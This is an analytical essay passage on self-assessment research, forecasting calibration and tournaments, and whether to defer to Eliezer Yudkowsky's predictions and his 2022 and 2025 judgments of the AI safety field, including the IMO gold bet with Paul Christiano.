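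Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that doing a task well often takes the same knowledge as judging whether someone has done it well. A person who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. To test this, they invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar group back to mark five other students' papers. The top students' marks followed the real scores more closely, with an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.37 for the bottom students. After marking, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs.

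In the card study, half the students then had a ten-minute lesson on solving such puzzles. Bottom-quarter students who took the lesson cut their estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. This is good evidence that knowledge helps people see their errors, but it comes from only 37 students and a puzzle with one famous trap. Anyone who learns the trick can see at once that nearly all their earlier answers were wrong. If the engineer has misunderstood labour markets, a ten-minute lesson is unlikely to reveal her mistake to her.

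### The statistical objection

The students' guesses were only weakly related to their scores. When two measures are weakly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be much nearer the middle on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. The worst students were therefore bound to guess too high on average, and the best too low. Kruger and Dunning knew this, but argued that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were far larger.

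But people also tend to rate themselves above average whatever their ability. In the three studies with definite answers, the average guess was the 61st, 68th and 61st percentile, although the true average must be about the 50th. The last two columns below subtract this shared excess from each guess.

| Test | Bottom quarter guessed too high by | Top quarter guessed too low by | Bottom, after subtracting the excess | Top, after subtracting the excess |
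|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 | 18 | 39 | 29 |
| Grammar | 51 | 19 | 33 | 37 |
| Cards | 40 | 11 | 29 | 22 |

Most of the difference between the lowest and highest scorers disappears, and on the grammar test it reverses. Fortune (2023) pointed out that on the logic test, the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the highest scorers 68%, so the two groups made nearly the same guess. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* takes this objection further, arguing that the effect compares the gap between guess and score with the score itself, so the score appears on both sides. If students of every ability guessed the 65th percentile on average, the bottom quarter would still overestimate themselves by about 52 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22.

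Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that on difficult tasks the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation, thinking you scored higher than you did, from overplacement, thinking you rank higher than you do. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores but believe that they did worse than others. If, for example, the top and bottom quarters both typically guess that they rank at the 35th percentile, the bottom quarter's guess is about 22 points too high and the top quarter's is about 52 too low.

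Later researchers looked for a deficit that these statistical effects couldn't produce. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared more than 900 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their scores on a reasoning test. If the least able were especially bad at judging themselves, their ratings should have scattered more widely around the general trend, or the trend should have bent at the low end. The researchers found no notable sign of either. In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with much larger samples. A mathematical model in which the ability to tell whether an answer is right depends on skill fitted the data better than one in which everybody is equally good at it.

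These results are compatible. People who are bad at grammar are probably worse at spotting their own grammatical errors, but this difference is fairly small compared with how badly nearly everyone judges their own ability. The effect therefore gives critics no special reason to suspect that a confident person is incompetent, though it offers that person little reassurance, because self-ratings carried little information at any level of ability.

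### What the best performers get wrong

The best students in Kruger and Dunning's studies knew roughly how well they had done. On average, those in the top quarter on the grammar test thought they had answered 16.9 questions correctly and had actually answered 16.4. They underrated their rank because they assumed that other students had also found the questions easy, and they corrected their estimates after seeing other students' papers.

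This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry about able people who aim too low. But it describes the top quarter of undergraduates, and the 2017 disputes were about people who believe they are one in a thousand. Students who do well on a short grammar test also differ from people who announce that they are exceptional, because the second group includes everyone who makes that claim wrongly.

Ability does not always bring self-knowledge. Hu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* that better learners were less accurate at monitoring their own learning. One would expect the opposite if learning well and judging one's learning were the same skill. However, remembering new material is very different from the expertise that Lewis and Yudkowsky argue about.

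### How overconfident people are, and what training does

Calibration studies compare how confident people are with how often they are right. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst describes 200 people who judged which of two American cities was larger. Their average confidence was 75%, but they were right 45% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so the questions must have been misleading. Dorst argues that a gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't by itself show that people reason badly.

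*Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask* found little general overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when they had to give a range that should contain the right number. Eliezer's one miss in ten came from the range format, which is harder, so his result is a little more impressive.

Pat objects that practice reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. The stranger replies that, according to a post by Constantin, Stanovich and West found in 1997 that 88% of participants were systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky concludes that Eliezer only has to do as well as the best tenth or so of undergraduates, which "does not strike me as a particularly harrowing challenge."

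This citation best fits *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence* (West and Stanovich, 1997). The study gave 123 students a knowledge test and a motor-skill game in which they predicted their performance before each round. On average, the students were overconfident in both. Studies of this kind usually call people overconfident if their average confidence exceeds the share of answers they got right. By that measure, luck would make a perfectly calibrated student look overconfident about half the time, and would sometimes keep a slightly overconfident student from being counted as such. The remaining 12% may therefore include some overconfident people and leave out some well-calibrated ones, and they aren't necessarily the most knowledgeable.

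Training helps people judge their own accuracy, but only to a limited extent. Bornstein and Zickafoose told participants about their overconfidence, which lowered their confidence without improving their calibration. Participants apparently became less sure of their right answers as well as their wrong ones. *Reasons for Confidence* tested a more specific remedy, in which people wrote down reasons for and against each answer before saying how sure they were. Writing down reasons why the chosen answer might be wrong was the part that helped.

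Yudkowsky's own practice is closer to this second kind. He once saw puzzling notes about a "boiler" on his refrigerator and guessed that they came from a computer game his wife was playing. He first put the probability at 90%, then cut it to 80% because 90% felt overconfident, and to 75% because there might be explanations he hadn't considered, before asking her. He was right, and decided he should perhaps have worried a little less about unknown alternatives. In another case he gave odds of five to one against a plot turn in a television show. It happened, and he adjusted more sharply. This is a sensible exercise, but he admits that he doesn't bet systematically, so there is no full record from which anyone could calculate how well it worked.

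### The Good Judgment Project

Full records exist for the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran as an entry in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a country leaving the euro by a certain date, and the project scored each forecast by its squared distance from what happened. It called roughly the top 2% of each year's volunteers "superforecasters" based on their scores, regardless of their credentials or their opinion of themselves.

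A top score after one year is partly luck, so later years are a better test of skill. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that people's scores correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. The 70% is surprisingly high, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would by itself keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in place. But the project had also put superforecasters in teams together, where they shared information and encouraged each other to work harder, and this probably explains some of their lasting advantage.

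The book also compares four ways of combining many people's forecasts. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of ordinary individuals working alone by about 10%. Prediction markets beat the ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. The project's winning forecasts came from formulas that gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the result closer to 0 or 100% because each person holds only part of the evidence.

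These results explain why both sides of the 2017 argument cited forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters also seem to have improved by working at it, which supports Yudkowsky's side. Tetlock and Gardner found that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* suggests a possible reason. People who were willing to consider evidence against their views gathered more information before making an estimate, which made their estimates better.

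Combined forecasts beat most of the people with excellent records, which supports Lewis. A superforecaster has good reason to keep most of her own view when she disagrees with a crowd of ordinary volunteers, but she should move most of the way towards eleven other superforecasters if they disagree with her. This is nearly what Lewis recommends, with the peers chosen by their scores, and it isn't far from how Yudkowsky treats Salamon. The project is less helpful to people who have no scores, since on their first day the future superforecasters could not show that they differed from the other volunteers who expected to do well.

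### Carrying skill into another field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people who are competent in one field pass judgment in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne considers several excuses trespassers might offer, such as that the other field has no real experts, that its experts are dogmatic, or that their own skills carry over. All three excuses appear in the 2017 debate.

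The last excuse is sometimes true, but it is hard to check from outside a field, because judging how much of a skill carries over requires some of the knowledge that outsiders lack. The engineer's mathematics will help her follow an economist's statistical model, but she still won't know which surveys undercount part-time workers, or that somebody tried her favourite method in the 1990s and abandoned it.

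A little study can make this worse. According to *Overconfidence among beginners*, people new to a task start out humble, but after a little experience their confidence quickly outpaces their performance. The same paper reports that young adults' ratings of their own financial literacy rise sharply while their knowledge rises slowly. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory education also leads people to claim more knowledge than they have. After six months of reading about the minimum wage, the engineer is at roughly the stage where she should expect to become overconfident.

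Some evidence favours outsiders. In a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and found that they did about as well outside their specialities as within them. But as a group they also failed to beat crude rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, so they had little specialist forecasting skill that an outsider would lack. The superforecasters successfully forecast elections, wars and oil prices, though always on questions with fixed wording and a deadline, usually within a year.

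*Individual differences in overconfidence* notes that researchers haven't settled whether overconfidence carries over from one task to another. Bornstein and Zickafoose found that people who were overconfident about what they had witnessed also tended to be overconfident about general knowledge. West and Stanovich found that confidence depended heavily on the task, but students who kept overrating themselves at the motor game after seeing their predictions fail were also more overconfident on the knowledge test. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) used baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across the three, though excessive certainty about one's answers might be. Good calibration on trivia is therefore only modest evidence of good calibration about one's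 own novel or research programme.

### Quick feedback and slow feedback

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The subject must have regular patterns, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. People who pick shares or predict politics decades ahead don't meet them, however experienced they are.

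People can learn their rank sooner when feedback comes faster. Suppose the engineer is right in 60% of her disagreements with experts and wants to distinguish this from the 50% she would get by luck. She will need about 150 settled disagreements, on average, before her record favours skill over luck by 20 to 1. That takes five months if one is settled every day, and more than twelve years if one is settled every month. On questions like the effect of a wage rise, experts may still be arguing about the data long afterwards, so she might see only a handful settled in her life.

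Even excellent feedback doesn't stop people from overrating themselves. Chess players have public ratings that change after every tournament, but Dean reports in *Overconfidence* that they still think they are better than they are. In 2025, Patrick Heck and colleagues published surveys of 3,388 tournament players who had played for almost 19 years on average. The players believed their true strength was 89 points above their official rating, enough to take about 63% of the points against an equally rated opponent. A year later, only about 11% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overrated themselves most, and the top-rated players were well calibrated.

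*Unskilled and optimistic* suggests why feedback may not be enough. The bridge players it describes knew fairly well how they ranked against one another, but still overestimated how well they would do in their next session. An official rating is useful even if the player doesn't accept it, because opponents and selectors can look it up. The player can use it too, if she is willing to believe it over her own impression.

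### Estimating your own rank

Suppose somebody rates their own ability two standard deviations above the average self-rating, which is higher than about 98% of people rate themselves. How good they are likely to be depends on how closely the rating follows real performance. The table assumes bell-shaped distributions. The first two correlations come from Kruger and Dunning's students, the third is the year-to-year figure for forecasters, and the last is an invented figure for a long and very reliable test.

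| What is two standard deviations above average | Correlation with later or actual performance | Best guess of percentile | Chance of being in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own guess of rank on the grammar test | 0.19 | 65th | 4% |
| Own guess of rank on the card test | 0.40 | 79th | 9% |
| One year's scored forecasts | 0.65 | 90th | 16% |
| A long, reliable test | 0.90 | 96th | 28% |

A very high opinion of oneself is some evidence of being above average, but hardly any evidence of being exceptional. A scored track record is much better evidence, though someone with a top score should expect to do somewhat worse next time, because the best scores usually include some good luck. The record also shows only how well the person does on that kind of question, compared with the kind of people who took the same test.

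Practice is weaker evidence of ability than a test, unless the practice was scored. The chess players still misjudged their own strength after almost two decades of play, and someone who has studied biases for years may have become better at reasoning, or only better at describing it. Eliezer says there is no large group of people who only imagine that they practised calibration and that it worked. That is a fair defence of people who recorded their scores, but not of the much larger group who remember their good predictions better than their bad ones.

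The feeling of being right can still help people judge which of their own claims are more likely to be true. Bornstein and Zickafoose's participants were overconfident overall, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. So if the engineer feels surer that the wage rise will hurt small restaurants than that it will hurt supermarkets, she may have some reason to think the first claim is more likely to be true. She can't use the feeling to judge whether she or the economists are more likely to be right about either claim, because she has never felt what they feel when they disagree with her.

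## What a track record licenses: Yudkowsky's predictions and the consensus's

Even if the retired engineer gives up her own view of the wage rise, she must decide whom to believe, because a few economists expect job losses. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a non-specialist can reasonably choose between rival experts, and described five kinds of evidence that could help.

| Evidence | What the engineer can do | How it may mislead her |
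|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Watch a debate and note who answers the other's points | A practised debater may look better and still be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Count the economists on each side | Some may only be repeating a respected colleague |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Look up degrees, posts and prizes | Both sides may have excellent ones |
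| Interests and biases | Find out who pays for the research | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Past record | Check what each side predicted about earlier wage rises | The predictions she finds may not be typical |

Goldman thought the past record might be a novice's best evidence. Only someone who knows astronomy can predict an eclipse over a particular town fifty years ahead, but on the day anyone in the town can see whether the astronomer was right. A record also satisfies the Independence principle, because checking earlier predictions against events doesn't rely on anyone's disputed reasoning.

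A record can still mislead the engineer if somebody has chosen what goes into it. Admirers repeat a forecaster's successes and critics collect the failures. Vague predictions are hard to score, since "wages policy will matter more in future" will seem true whatever happens. An economist who correctly predicted that five wage rises wouldn't reduce employment may only have foreseen the boom in which all five took place, in which case her five successes count as little more than one. She may also be much better at predicting employment than inflation. The engineer also needs to know how hard the predictions were. If nine wage rises in ten cause no measurable job losses, anyone could be right 90% of the time by always predicting none.

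### Lewis's good contrarians

Lewis accepts that some people who often reject expert opinion do better than chance. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose investments mostly fail but occasionally pay off enormously. He thinks even the best of these contrarians are wrong more often than right when they disagree with experts, partly because they take radical positions in fields where they have no good explanation for why the experts would be wrong.

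Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary dissenter from a consensus is right 10% of the time and a good contrarian 30% of the time. When the good contrarian disputes a consensus, everyone should become noticeably less sure of it. It may also make sense to pay somebody to investigate, if the benefit should the contrarian be right is more than about three times the cost of investigating. But the contrarian and anyone who defers to them should still expect to be wrong.

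Lewis credits the philosopher William MacAskill with a further warning that many apparently good contrarians may just have been lucky. If 1,000 people each take five unpopular positions, and every position has a 10% chance of being right, about nine of them will be right at least three times. Those nine will look like exceptional thinkers, but their sixth unpopular position will still have only a 10% chance of being right.

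Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong track record, which counted against modesty, and he correctly guessed that Lewis would cite the same record in favour of modesty. Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. He said that specialists in religion, animal consciousness, free will and quantum mechanics were usually unimpressed by the rationalist community's answers, even when they agreed with the conclusions. One reader replied that this didn't match his own conversations with physicists. Lewis admitted that nobody was likely to settle most of these questions soon, so nobody could use them to judge whether the rationalists or the specialists were right.

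Bensinger argued that it was no coincidence for one community to be ahead on several philosophical questions, because the same ideas about minds, physics and reasoning applied to all of them. This shared basis makes the claim more believable but weakens the record as evidence. If the ideas are mistaken, the answers will all be wrong, so a dozen answers are closer to one independent test than to twelve.

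Another reader quoted Yudkowsky's remark about his "amazing bet-losing capability" and contrasted him with the economist Bryan Caplan, who usually backs the consensus and had won all his bets. Yudkowsky's remark sounds like a joke. A long winning streak also proves little unless we know the odds, since someone who bets only on strong favourites should win nearly every time. The same reader quoted Carl Shulman as saying he had seen Yudkowsky's approach fail repeatedly, with fewer successes. Shulman replied that his view was more favourable than the quotation might suggest. None of them produced a list of predictions with their outcomes.

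### Yudkowsky's predictions

Nobody can calculate Yudkowsky's calibration from his best-known predictions, because he gave few of them a probability. The table includes successes and failures, but it isn't a random sample of what he has said.

| Prediction | Stated odds | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 (1999) | "My own guess" | Wrong |
| His team's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020 (2001) | "Probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong |
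| AI that doesn't share human goals could cause a catastrophe and deserves serious attention (2000s) | None | Many experts now take the risk seriously, but whether it will happen is unresolved |
| A small team with a few deep insights will build an AI that improves itself abruptly (2008) | None, but he treated it as the typical scenario | Large companies with enormous computing power have led instead |
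| CERN's physicists won't find the Higgs boson | A bet | Lost in 2012 |
| An AI will be capable of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 (2021) | At least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |

Ben Garfinkel describes the first two predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The institute at first tried to build such an AI, and one of its projects was a programming language called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language, but little seems to have come of it. Yudkowsky has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003.

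Yudkowsky's best-known success is recognising the danger of advanced AI early, though he spent his first years in the field trying to build such AI himself. He changed his mind when hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and he and Bostrom did more than anyone else to persuade others that it mattered. This is good evidence that he can recognise an important neglected question, but weaker evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. He recalls putting the chance at around 50% in the early 2010s, but people would have needed to work on the problem even if the true chance had been 5%.

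Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction came from a long debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a small programming team whose AI becomes able to rewrite itself, after which its intelligence explodes. Hanson put more weight on computing power and the amount of knowledge an AI would need. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the following decade better, because progress has depended on huge amounts of data and computation. He also notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. One reader of Garfinkel's essay would have marked Hanson down more than Yudkowsky, but gave both a lot of credit for seeing so early that AI would matter.

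The Higgs boson bet is the clearest case in the table of Yudkowsky opposing a scientific consensus and losing. But particle physicists can settle questions by experiment, so the bet is weak evidence of how he does against experts who get poor feedback, which is where he thinks outsiders have a chance.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's best-documented prediction comes from a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also disputes much of what Yudkowsky says about the alignment field. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. They staked credibility instead of money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem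 in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano worked out in advance how much the result should matter. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain "1 bit of epistemic credit", because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Someone who had considered the two equally reliable might move to odds of two to one in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold, but would hardly move otherwise. One commenter thought even this update was far too strong, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

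In comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later specified what would count. The developers had to finish the system before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The system would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

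Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard that month. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI hadn't officially entered but had tested its model on the same problems. The market resolved in favour of gold, so Yudkowsky won. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the resolution.

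But neither man expected this outcome, and Yudkowsky had committed only to a probability of at least 16%. One commenter estimated 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but he was uneasy because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be defending the more unusual view. If the second commenter was right, Yudkowsky beat one sceptical colleague because his estimate was closer to the specialists' than Christiano's was.

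The two systems were also somewhat lucky with the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both solved the same five of the six, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less. He had first thought gold was much more than five years away, but became more optimistic within a week, after looking at old problems. He attributed some of his original pessimism to overrating the difficulty of Olympiad problems. But he acknowledged that AI's progress in mathematics since then had been near the top tenth of what he had expected, so he had also been too cautious about AI.

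### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote his essay because Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many newcomers seemed to be adopting this view out of respect for him. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Besides the failed predictions, he cited arguments he thought Yudkowsky had treated as far more conclusive than they were. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

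Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. The selection matters because a critic could list six errors by someone who was right about 54 of 60 bold claims. In his later reflections on the essay, Garfinkel explained that he had been trying to describe the belief that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Showing this would have made the examples much stronger evidence than six arbitrary mistakes, but he realised that he couldn't defend the claim and dropped it. He also conceded that he hadn't properly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's years of work on the subject, and so had given too little support for his main conclusion.

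Garfinkel still thought that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay that anyone might have written. He answered that few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then help found an organisation to prevent it. This is a fair reply, and the old prediction does resemble the current one, because in both Yudkowsky expected a new technology to end the world soon unless a few people found a solution in time.

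The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the essay penalized originality. He argued that forecasting next year's events is very different from opening up a new subject, where "a mixed track record is the price of entry." Most people with cleaner-looking records have never made a large claim. He added that people who report their credence by their own lights, as Lewis recommends, will also look worse than people who report an all-things-considered one. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but didn't think this made his probabilities more reliable. The first person to take an idea seriously may have had better judgment, or may just have needed less evidence to be convinced, and may since have become attached to the idea.

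Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview considerable weight. His example was an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and other researchers give them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces a combined probability of about 20%. This makes the organisation look twice as valuable as it would if Yudkowsky's opinion were ignored. Ngo thought that a factor of two seldom changes a decision about grants in a field this uncertain.

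Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the differences were often far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought AI was 99.99% certain to kill everyone. At that level of risk, preventing deadly pandemics could save humanity's future in only one possible world in 10,000, compared with half of them at a 50% risk. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would give them more than 50%. Someone choosing what to read or which research to fund would act very differently depending on whether they trusted Shah or Yudkowsky.

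Ngo eventually argued that people should judge a thinker by how well the thinker's past advice would have worked, and use the accuracy of their predictions only as a rough guide to this. His example was a forecaster who correctly sees that computing power will drive AI progress but thinks nobody can influence the future. That person could predict well but have no useful advice. Shah agreed in principle but doubted that anyone could evaluate Yudkowsky's past advice sensibly, because there is too little of it and luck plays too large a part. Predictions at least provide more cases. Both points seem right, so the available evidence is mostly about the accuracy of a thinker's predictions, when people need evidence about the quality of the thinker's advice.

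### How well the consensus predicted AI

Yudkowsky's errors would matter less if the people he disagrees with had made equally bad ones. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 3%.

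By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's later assessment, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened on an Olympiad gold and three standard tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. The table compares forecasts of the gold using the squared-distance score from the oak example, in which lower is better.

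| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano (2021) | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists (2022) | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky (2021) | 16% | 0.71 |
| Prediction market (early 2022) | 40% | 0.36 |

Yudkowsky gave the result seven times as much probability as the superforecasters did, although they made their forecasts later and had proven records on other subjects. But the prediction market on the same question did much better than he did. One trader reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%. The comparison is rough, because the market used play money, behaved oddly at first, and was worded slightly differently from the tournament. Still, some of the people available to consult in early 2022 plainly expected faster progress than Yudkowsky had committed to.

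Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the specialists. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the specialists may have done better on AI partly because they expected more from technology in general. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as Lewis would expect, but even the median didn't clearly beat the formula that continued the trend.

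The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a smaller contest to forecast AI test results from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters again underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This suggests that general forecasting skill isn't enough when a subject changes quickly, and that knowledge of the subject helps people adjust.

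Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were about right or fairly close on four of five AI tests. On the fifth, which measures hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Many of these forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, and they were predicting only a short way ahead.

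More recent forecasts may again have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions, made in April and May, of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both groups are correcting their errors after the fact. They expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as experts.

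So the consensus deserves less deference on the speed of AI progress than its members' credentials and scores suggest. That doesn't mean we should defer to Yudkowsky instead. Around 2000 he expected AI to surpass humans within a decade or so, which was far too early, and his 2021 estimate was too low compared with the market's. In the years between, he was right that AI would become extremely important but mostly wrong about who would build it and how.

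### Predicting AI and judging research

If the engineer had correctly predicted unemployment for ten years, that would have shown that she understood the labour market, but not that she could tell which economists were doing useful research. Similarly, someone could be right about how fast AI will improve and still be a poor judge of whether a particular safety method will work.

If powerful AI arrives sooner than most researchers expect, they have less time to make it safe, and a research programme that would have succeeded in forty years may fail. Yudkowsky's better forecasts therefore give some support to the claim that the field is running out of time. They give much less support to the claim that the field is making no progress, and hardly any to the claim that its members couldn't recognise progress if they saw it.

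In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their opinions about humanity's long-term risks. This is another reason for caution, because a good record on settled questions didn't identify which side of the larger dispute was more trustworthy. The institute will be able to check again after 2030, when more of the questions have answers.

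A few of Yudkowsky's judgments concerned research, so they are more relevant than his Olympiad forecast. He was confident in Flare and in his own early theory of AI, and neither led to an advanced system. He spent two months on a training script that Salamon had doubted, and it failed. He was also sure that Bostrom could achieve nothing at a university, and he was wrong. This last judgment is the closest to a verdict on AI safety, because it was a pessimistic prediction about other people's work. But it is only one case, and we know about it because Yudkowsky told it as a lesson. He may have judged many other projects correctly without anyone recording it.

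A useful record would consist of dated predictions about research. Suppose Yudkowsky and the researchers agreed on a goal that would count as real progress, and he gave each of several alignment projects a 5% chance of meeting it while they gave each a 40% chance. Each failure would favour his judgment by about 1.6 to 1, so five independent failures would favour it by about ten to one. A single success would favour the researchers by eight to one, nearly cancelling all five failures. The goal would be hard to choose because someone who thinks the field can't recognise progress may not accept the goals its members propose.

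## Can one thinker rightly judge the AI safety field incompetent?

Yudkowsky's mixed record as a forecaster doesn't settle whether he is a good judge of alignment research. His harshest published judgment of that research comes at the end of "AGI Ruin", after 36 numbered reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone.

### The verdict in 2022

Yudkowsky writes that AI safety doesn't appear to him to be "remotely productive" on the problems that could be lethal. He thinks almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. That is enough to get them funded, so they have no reason to risk failing at something harder. He adds that the field has no "recognition function", a dependable way to tell real progress from its imitation, so a billion dollars would mostly buy noise and drown out the little progress that people were making elsewhere.

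He doesn't think hiring famous scientists would help. They earned their reputations in fields where people quickly learn which results are good, and they may do much worse without that feedback. He also thinks funders couldn't tell good alignment work from bad unless he evaluated everything himself, and he lacks the stamina for that. He has slightly more hope in promising large rewards to be paid after good work is done. But whoever pays them must still recognise good work, so this helps only if its quality becomes easier to see with time.

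Yudkowsky then says that reading the list and agreeing with it doesn't make someone his peer or a core alignment researcher. That takes the ability to write it "from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which apparently nobody did in the five years or so when he was busy with other things. He admits that the list is certain to contain errors, though correcting them might not improve the outlook. Finding and fixing them, he says, takes the same ability as writing the list. He allows that someone else may have known it all but been unable to write it up clearly, though he isn't hopeful that this is so.

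Yudkowsky's verdict also applies his 2017 attack on modesty. He complains that few organisations even see the need for a pretend plan, which could fool effective altruists too "modest" to trust their own judgment that it has obvious holes. His pessimism extended beyond researchers. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post from two months before the list, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

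### What changed by 2026

MIRI hosts a shorter version of the essay, which Yudkowsky last updated on 21 May 2025. It keeps the main accusations but drops nearly everything about how other researchers compare with him.

| In 2022 | In May 2025 |
|---|---|
| The field isn't remotely productive and can't recognise progress | Kept almost word for word |
| Researchers avoid harder work "that they'll fail at" | They avoid harder work "that they're likely to fail at" |
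| A peer is someone who could have written the list unprompted | Removed |
| Some of the analysis is certainly mistaken | Removed |
| Famous scientists from other fields probably wouldn't help | Removed |
| No mention of bridges | Developers take less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge |

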